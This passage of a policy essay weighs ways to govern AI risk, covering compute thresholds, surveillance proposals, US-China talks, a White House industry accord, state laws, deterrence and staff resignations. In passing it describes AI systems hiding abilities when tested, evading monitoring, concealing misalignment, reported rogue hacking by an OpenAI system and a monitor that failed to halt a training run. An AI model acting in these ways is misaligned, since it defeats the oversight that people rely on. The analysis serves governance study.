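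A government could keep lowering the threshold, but to catch the same capability it would have to divide the threshold by six every year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that California's technology department must report annually, beginning in 2027, on whether the state's thresholds need updating. A yearly report is barely frequent enough, even if the legislature acts on it at once. Each reduction would also make the rules apply to more companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the former White House adviser's objection that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and give the richest laboratories an advantage. Sacks said leading models used about a hundred times that much computation. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, suggest that most Claude models used less than ten times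 the threshold.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Some of those proposals assume that publishing better algorithms is safe because only monitored clusters are large enough to be dangerous. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the proposals' designers had thought, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan's "most" may not include the strongest models, and Nesov guessed that matching one of them would take about 10^26 operations even with the newest methods.

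I think Nesov is right that the starting point matters, but a higher one adds less time than one might expect. Suppose wider surveillance would need to be reconsidered once a single server with eight H100s could train a dangerous system in a year, using about 10^23 operations. A system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would reach that point in just under four years, and one that takes a hundred times as many would reach it in about six and a half. If efficiency grew only threefold a year, these times would be about six years and ten and a half years. Some methods may also work well only on large clusters, which would further slow the decline in the computation needed.

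Even then, watching people would not be the obvious next step. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that following new chips from the factory still works when thresholds are low, because inspectors track each chip individually, and that the search for hidden chips fails first. Governments could therefore gain a lot by registering chips soon, before small numbers of missing ones become dangerous. But the analysis leaves out consumer chips. If networks of home computers could train dangerous systems, checks based on AI chips would no longer be enough, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges. The dangerous materials would be in people's homes, as in "easy nukes", and something like the Panopticon would be harder to dismiss.

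Part of that problem already exists for published models, because retraining one takes far too little compute to reach any monitoring threshold. So far, published models have not been capable enough to devastate civilization. Whether future ones will be depends on what developers choose to publish.

### What would an inspector look for?

Bostrom says that the feasibility of preventive policing depends on how long the dangerous act takes, how observable it is, and whether the police can distinguish it from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months and is hard to hide, so the first two factors favour policing. But it is very hard to distinguish a dangerous training run from a safe one. A police officer who finds someone assembling a bomb knows what it is, whereas two training runs could use the same chips, the same amount of electricity and nearly the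 same code, and only one of them could produce a system with dangerous goals.

The Panopticon would be no better. A freedom officer watching a developer's whole staff through their tags would see engineers run tests, argue about the results, decide that the system was safe and launch it. If the engineers were careless, the officer might see them skip a test because a deadline was close, which is common in offices. Bostrom's argument supports the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and deploying an AI system isn't such an act.

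Inspectors can only enforce rules about things they can observe, such as whether a model is below a certain size, whether its developer ran certain tests, or whether a year passed before deployment. Whether such a rule works depends on the type of vulnerability. If two states would both rather wait (Type-2a), each needs to know only that the other hasn't trained a system, not whether that system is misaligned. But an inspector would approve a system with a hidden defect that every test had missed (Type-0).

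Rules of this kind also stop harmless systems. If one large training run in ten produced a dangerous system, a ban on all of them would block nine safe systems for each dangerous one. That is a better ratio than in Bostrom's example, where a hundred innocent people are imprisoned for every plotter, and the ban would send nobody to prison. But the safe systems might have cured diseases, and their developers would have good reason to lobby against the ban.

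A better measurement might allow a narrower rule. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks, including that the measure ignores the later stage of reinforcement learning. Radar Digital gives his example of three Claude Sonnet models that had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone might encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could make alignment worse.

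Anthropic prefers to combine measures of what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems. These indicate danger better than a count of operations does. A model that can't evade monitoring is safer whatever its goals, so an inspector who could establish that it can't would not need to detect misalignment directly. But the evidence would come from tests, and a model that recognised it was being tested might hide its abilities.

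Reporting what AI systems do is another partial answer, if the rules cover the right events. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Senate Bill 53 did not apply to the hacking by OpenAI's system, which the state senator Scott Wiener called a mistake. People could see the misbehaviour once it had happened, and the gap was in the law.

### Provably beneficial surveillance

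Nielsen thinks Bostrom's proposal deserves more than "reflexive dismissal", though he would be extremely hesitant to live under it. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks and leave everyone at least as free as they are now. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, based on mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

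The name is a response to proposals for "provably safe AI", which Nielsen thinks would work only if well-meaning people built all the powerful systems. He argues that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, and better suited to prevention. He is also struck by how little harm large technology companies have done with the data they hold. Apple, for example, has far more information about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about a typical citizen. Most surveillance agencies have worked with little outside oversight or competition, so he expects many of their worst abuses would be fairly easy to reduce.

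Nielsen offers no design, but Bostrom describes a possible feature called structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Monitoring of computing power would be a good place to try this. A power meter doesn't reveal anybody's messages, and a traffic fingerprint reveals very little until an operator has to account for it. The monitoring would mostly affect the privacy of a few companies and governments rather than that of the whole population.

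Nielsen's hope that surveillance of this kind would lead to safe superintelligence seems to me too optimistic for misaligned AI. His proposal has more to offer on guaranteeing people's privacy than on the separate problem of recognising a threat. Biologists could list dangerous viruses for a surveillance system to look for, but nobody can yet write a similar list for the goals of an AI system. Even a perfectly trustworthy inspector would therefore have to fall back on limiting how powerful the systems are.

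## Is global governance needed, or is agreement among a few developers enough?

An agreement between the United States and China could prevent a race to deploy misaligned AI without anything like a world government, because nearly every developer near the frontier is under the jurisdiction of one of the two. An agreement among the leading companies would be easier to reach but much weaker, since the companies just behind them could continue development. Either would work only while few organizations can build a dangerous system. As of early December 2026, neither agreement existed, and the promises companies and governments had made did not oblige anyone to slow down.

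### What Bostrom asks of global governance

In the "safe first strike" scenario, every state would be better off if nobody attacked, but each has a strong reason to attack first. Bostrom argues that effective global governance would make this problem trivial to solve, because an authority above the states could forbid the attack. It could order them all to dismantle their nuclear weapons and could send inspectors wherever necessary, or it could keep its own arsenal in case anyone tried to rearm. But such an authority would be difficult to create.

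The authority would have to be extremely reliable at solving coordination problems in which failure means devastation, such as preventing wars between great powers and halting arms races in weapons of mass destruction. It would not have to make states cooperate on much else, and the argument does not require its methods to be fully legitimate. Bostrom writes that, in theory, a single superpower would be enough if it were dominant enough to impose a plan on the rest of the world in a sufficiently dire emergency, though he is describing the minimum that would work and not recommending it.

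With AI, though, a state may be most likely to gain that much power by building superintelligence first, and by then it would already have taken the risk that its dominance was supposed to remove.

Some dangers can also be controlled only if every state takes part. Bostrom considers a technology that could kill billions of people if misused once. He compares a country that refused to control it, even out of respect for its citizens' privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. A country that let its companies publish the weights of a dangerous AI model would pose a similar problem, since people everywhere could download them.

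The Cold War suggests that governments can't count on cooperating once a danger becomes obvious. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, and scrapping most of their weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom adds that by the time one reluctant country is ready to sign an agreement, another may have changed its mind. A hidden defect in an AI system would make delay even more likely, because it would be easy to deny.

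### How few would have to agree?

In December 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models. Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, are also American and have enough chips to compete. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The best-known developer elsewhere, France's Mistral, is further behind. Nearly all of these roughly ten companies are under the jurisdiction of the United States or China.

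China is further behind in chips than in models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get a licence for, and that they had ordered few.

The number of developers outside an agreement matters more than the number inside it. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, each developer has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly deploying a harmful system, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent. If three of them agree to wait and keep their word, the chance falls to 29 per cent. With twenty developers, the same agreement among three lowers the chance only from 97 to 95 per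 cent.

Negotiations can fail even when only a few parties are involved. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and under the Baruch Plan it offered to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

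The table compares four arrangements that governments or companies might use for AI.

| Arrangement | Members | Enforcement | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among companies | Whichever companies sign | Reputation, and the threat that others will leave | Free to carry on |
| National or state law | Large developers within the law's reach | Regulators, fines and courts | Covered once they cross a threshold, but not abroad |
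| Agreement between the United States and China | Two governments, and through them their companies | Each government polices its own companies, and can retaliate if the other cheats | Covered in both countries; elsewhere, mainly by control of chips |
| Global treaty | Most states | Inspections, sanctions and perhaps force | Covered everywhere except in states that stay out |

### What the companies have promised

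On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies accepted. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for the results.

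The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board review by then. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

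The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A good auditor might find misalignment that the developer had missed, which would help in a Type-0 case.

However, the accord does little to slow a race between developers, because a company could keep every promise in it and still train its next model as fast as it liked. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it.

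### May competitors agree to slow down?

If AI companies agreed to hold back their best models, they might break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals not to sell better products looks a lot like such an agreement.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Informal support from the White House may not be enough either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had acted together to raise prices pointed out that federal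 officials knew about it. The Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity.

Antitrust law still allows companies a fair amount of cooperation. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a safety standard against its harm to competition, so developers can probably share testing methods. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A joint ceiling on capabilities, like the one OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki has proposed, would be legally riskier. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue, as it did in 2020 for drug makers who wanted to share information about manufacturing antibody treatments for COVID-19. Antitrust law therefore need not prevent a slowdown, but it gives companies a reason to get the government's explicit permission first.

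### What state laws add

A law can bind a company that would never have signed an agreement. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

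These laws deal with newcomers better than the accord does, because they apply to a new company as soon as it grows large enough. But the penalties are small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than even the smallest developer covered by the act earns in a day. The laws also mostly require disclosure, so a developer that openly described a risky plan and reported every incident on time might comply with them until it caused a catastrophe.

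State laws can't reach developers in China, and an American start-up that downloads a Chinese model is usually too small to fall under them. Federal rules would cover more companies, but the main federal process for reviewing frontier models is voluntary and secret. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy is especially harmful to international agreement, because a foreign government that can't see how the United States checks its own developers has little reason to trust the results.

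### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI, but not about limiting it. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping urged safeguards during a White House visit in September, while Trump resisted curbs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the visit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

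The US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese wrote "AI". In November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

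An incident channel could give states in a trust dilemma some of the reassurance they need. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that by 17 November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel also wouldn't help if a system hid its misalignment, because neither government would know there was anything to report.

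When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that both governments had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human being involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Even if both governments honour it, it doesn't cover civilian developers, who build the most capable systems and use them internally long before any army does.

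Meanwhile, the US and China are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the fragile improvement in relations. The restrictions slow the closest followers, which gives American companies more time to be careful, but they also give Beijing a reason to see any proposed limit on AI as another way of keeping China behind.

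Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The dialogue so far includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### What would a treaty look like?

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and open to other countries. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, as well as research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. It would also monitor every cluster larger than about 16 H100 chips.

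The ban on research is the most intrusive part of the agreement, but without it the limit on training would soon become ineffective. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in a little over two and a half years. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they concede that the political will does not yet exist.

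Under the draft, coalition members would keep advanced chips from countries outside the coalition and, as a last resort, could use force to stop a project that threatened to create superintelligence. This is close to Bostrom's idea of powerful states imposing a rescue plan on everyone else, except that the powerful states would be acting under a treaty.

A less demanding option is a framework convention, in which states agree on general aims and negotiate limits later. The Straits Times reports that Singapore has proposed one on AI safety at the United Nations. The record of such conventions is mixed. States signed the framework for protecting the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed on limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. They signed the climate convention in 1992, but its first binding limits, in the Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005.

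The United States is unlikely to support global governance of AI soon. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House's science and technology office, told a summit in India in February that the country rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). An administration that rejects a global institution could still make a deal with one rival, as the talks with Beijing suggest.

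An agreement among a few parties can also grow into a global one. The United States and the Soviet Union did most of the drafting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it opened for signature in 1968, and nearly every country has since joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four now have nuclear weapons. These exceptions have not so far led to devastation, but four exceptions to an AI agreement might be far too many if a single deployment of misaligned AI could devastate civilization.

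### Deterrence without an agreement

States might restrain each other without a formal agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because its own survival would be threatened whether the rival succeeded or lost control. It would spy on the project, then sabotage it with cyberattacks, and if necessary bomb the data centres. Since each state knows this, each has reason not to try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

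They want governments to stabilize this situation by stating what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and getting better at seeing what rivals are doing. They combine deterrence with efforts to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups.

Deterrence suits Type-2a well in some respects, because it needs only a few powerful states and they do not have to trust one another. But it depends on noticing a project in time and being able to stop it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to a state, having its project destroyed is worth −5, and *p* is the chance that a rival both notices the project and stops it. The state's expected payoff from going ahead is 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, so it holds back only if *p* is above two thirds. A rival that notices 80 per cent of projects and stops 80 per cent of those it notices succeeds 64 per cent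 of the time, which is slightly too low to deter the state.

Jason Ross Arnold criticizes the proposal in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that spies may miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needs no new data centre, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one, which could start a war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would also need clear lines that a rival must not cross. The lines would have to come early, because a project might go from harmless to unstoppable faster than a government could decide to attack it.

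The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everybody can see. Here a state would strike first, in peacetime, based on its own estimate of what a computer program might soon be able to do. Defenders of the idea can reply that a state doesn't need to be certain of an attack to fear one, and that governments already sabotage each other's weapons programmes. Still, a threat that only sometimes works is a poor substitute for an agreement when one failure could be catastrophic. The threat also wouldn't prevent an accident with a system that both states wrongly believed to be safe.

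### Giving rivals a share

Bostrom himself has proposed something much less drastic than a world authority. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he considers letting private companies build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) under the laws of their own country, while selling shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments and ordinary savers. He argues that this would be more inclusive than a secret national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and more practical than an international laboratory like CERN.

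A race might be less dangerous if the losers held shares in the winner, because losing would be easier to bear. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, halving the enmity between two teams that know each other's capabilities lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent. If shares reduced enmity that much, they would remove more than a third of the risk in this model.

It is doubtful that shares in a foreign developer would console a government. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and officials in Beijing could expect their shares in an American company to be frozen too during a crisis over Taiwan. Those officials may also care more about military security than about dividends. Foreign investment would also give developers more money to race with. The proposal seems better suited to calming resentment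 among countries that have no frontier developer than to restraining China, the one serious rival.

### When the few become many

An agreement among American companies that left out China would give them some time for safety research, but probably not enough. On Gan's figures, which are only illustrative, a follower six months behind would catch up after a year, about five months before the American companies could finish the research they needed.

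Including the Chinese government would extend the pause, because the next followers are further behind and depend on chips that the United States and its allies control. It would also address the release of model weights by Chinese developers, which no American agreement can prevent. These developers publish the weights of many of their best models. If that continues, anyone might be able to download a model with a dangerous capability within a year of that capability first appearing in an American laboratory, and the number of organizations that would have to agree could rise from ten to thousands.

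American companies already rely on Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. A report by the Republican chairs of two U.S. House committees names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairs warn that replacing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

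That advice makes sense if the worry is dependence on China, but it could increase the risk from misaligned AI, because a published American model would be just as impossible to recall as a Chinese one. Barring a model from government contracts does not stop a start-up in another country from modifying it carelessly. Governments still have a chance to decide which future models should stay unpublished.

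A two-power agreement should therefore cover publishing models as well as training them, from the start. Both governments have reasons to accept such a rule. Neither wants terrorists or reckless amateurs to have a system that could destroy it, and China already requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. The rule would cost Chinese developers business, since they have won many of their foreign customers by giving models away, and American companies that charge for theirs would face less competition.

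If dangerous systems became cheap anyway, a pact between two governments would no longer be enough, and Bostrom's stronger demands would matter more. Every state would have to control its own developers, and somebody would have to deal with the states that refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first nuclear test, and governments had that much time only because bombs stayed expensive. In AI, by contrast, Chinese developers have usually taken about seven months to match the best American models.

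## Can developers be made less reckless?

Governments and employees can push AI developers to be less reckless, and this would reduce the risk considerably while only a handful of companies can build dangerous systems. Once a hundred companies can build them, even making the average developer much more careful would achieve little, because one reckless deployment may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

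### Changing motives

Bostrom calls this preference modification, changing what people want rather than how many people there are. He thinks it would do little against a Type-1 vulnerability, where halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. In the "easy nukes" scenario, one willing user in each of several hundred cities would be enough for catastrophe, and he can't imagine reducing the residual below that level without re-engineering human nature.

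Bostrom is more hopeful about Type-2a, where the outcome may depend on two superpowers or a handful of states. Making a few governments more peaceable would be difficult, but easier than converting nearly everyone who wants to destroy a city. For Type-2b, a campaign would have to change the habits of billions of people and compete with the advertisers, religions and schools that already try to influence them.

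Reckless AI developers are few, as in a Type-2a vulnerability, but one may be enough to cause a catastrophe, as in Type-1. The value of making developers less reckless therefore depends on how many developers there are. The table shows the chance that at least one is reckless, assuming that each has the same independent probability of being reckless.

| Chance that each developer is reckless | Five developers | Twenty developers | A hundred developers |
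|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |

With five developers, cutting the rate from 20 to 10 per cent lowers the total risk by more than a third, to 41 per cent. With a hundred developers, the same cut has almost no effect, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent to bring the total risk down to 41 per cent.

It also matters which developers improve. Suppose four companies each have a 5 per cent chance of being reckless and a fifth has a 60 per cent chance. The chance that at least one is reckless is again 67 per cent. Halving the risk at all four careful companies lowers this only to 64 per cent, whereas halving it at the fifth lowers it to 43 per cent. Appeals to conscience are likely to work best on companies that are already careful, where improvement reduces the overall risk less.

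### Beliefs, concern for others and incentives

A developer may be reckless because it underestimates the risk, because it cares too little about the people who would suffer, or because it benefits from moving fast. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saw a different problem at each company. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood them, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, better evidence of danger might help at OpenAI but would help much less at Anthropic.

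Selfishness probably explains less of developers' recklessness than one might expect. Krueger expects somewhat selfish people to gamble with extinction. But a 1 per cent risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, which should seem as bad as dying 80 times even to someone who cares about a stranger only a millionth as much as about themselves. A person who understands this and still goes ahead must doubt the risk, be unmoved by such large numbers, or believe that somebody else would build the system anyway, and more altruism would not correct any of these.

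Incentives can also shape beliefs. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, admits in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT's release changed his mind. Further evidence may have little effect on researchers whose careers and fortunes depend on dismissing it.

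### Learning from nuclear power

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026. He argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

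华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese summary of his essay, adds that to his knowledge he never met a colleague in three and a half years who had practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. It also describes a training run in which the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model. Someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

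The nuclear industry shows that a careless culture can improve. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each plant. A bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The government also tightened its rules, so the inspections don't account for all of the improvement.

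American nuclear operators had a strong reason to police one another, since another serious accident anywhere might have closed all their plants. AI companies may similarly fear public anger. But they also have a great deal to gain from overtaking one another, which most of the nuclear operators did not, because they were local monopolies at the time.

Even a mature safety culture can fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold back the cooling water. The owner had persuaded the regulator to let it postpone the shutdown needed for an inspection.

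Nuclear safety habits would help with failures like the ignored alarm, where an automatic shutdown is an obvious improvement. They would help less with hidden misalignment, which inspectors can't yet recognise. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and improving live monitoring. In the week Robinson resigned, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, so its safeguards had some effect.

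### Whistleblowers and lawsuits

Whistleblowers can give a company more reason to be careful by making carelessness harder to hide, and rewards seem to encourage them. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large corporate frauds in the United States and found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where the law often offers them a share of the money recovered, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

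AI employees have more often faced a penalty. Until journalists exposed the practice in 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, according to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026). Few of his colleagues would give up so much to speak freely. Shortly before Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly for mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and the resignation, but other employees may still have become more cautious about speaking.

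Most of the whistleblower protections in California's Senate Bill 53 cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trained models, as Coxon did, might not qualify. Whistleblowing is also of limited use when the alarming facts are already public, because protecting the people who disclose a problem doesn't give the company a way to solve it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by publicly agreeing that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

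Liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a deployment has a 1 per cent chance of killing 1.2 billion people. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the expected harm would be $120 trillion. Nolan reports that Anthropic's planned share sale could value it at close to $2 trillion. A company that size can't lose more than its entire value, so its expected loss from lawsuits would be at most $20 billion, or one six-thousandth of the expected harm. If the deployment were worth $30 billion to shareholders, they would still profit on average.

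To get around this problem, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay while it still existed. This could work well if dangerous systems usually cause lesser accidents first, but it would do little to deter a developer whose first serious accident was the catastrophe.

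### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Bengio grants that employees of frontier companies have good reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He urges people who put safety first to leave. They could join LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design.

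The obvious reply is that if cautious people leave, the incautious ones will make the decisions. People in the field call this evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its hottest molecules escape. The writer Scott Alexander develops the point in *Against SURA* (2026). He would prefer a global pause on AI development. If governments never agree to one, he wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasts, and to use that time to study alignment with their most advanced systems. This plan needs strong alignment teams inside those companies, which mass resignations would weaken.

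OpenAI's experience in 2024 gives some support to both sides. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its Superalignment team, left in May, and the company disbanded the team. It also disbanded Miles Brundage's team when he resigned in October. Departures therefore weakened the company's safety work. But *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes that Fortune had reported that the Superalignment team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, so its members may have had little influence even while they stayed.

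Whether resignations reduce the risk depends on how likely they are to lead to regulation. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers has a 20 per cent chance of being reckless, and resignations at one of them raise its chance to 30 per cent. The chance that at least one is reckless rises from 67 to 71 per cent. If the publicity led to rules that halved every developer's chance, that figure would instead fall to 44 per cent. The resignations would reduce the risk on average if they had more than about a 15 per cent chance of producing such rules. Alexander thinks proposals of this kind would add little or nothing to the chance of a global pause. Antonin reports that Coxon's announcement received more than 115 million views and that lawmakers called for regulation, but by December the United States still had no binding federal limit on AI development.

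The effect of a departure also depends on which job the person leaves and what they do next. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, so his departure didn't make Anthropic's safety team smaller. Joe Benton left that team for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety. His expertise will still be useful at METR, and his move doesn't add another competitor. Anthropic's own founders, however, left OpenAI partly over safety and started a competing company. If people left to start a sixth frontier company in the example, the total risk would rise from 67 to 71 per cent, even if the new company were only half as likely to be reckless as each of the existing five.

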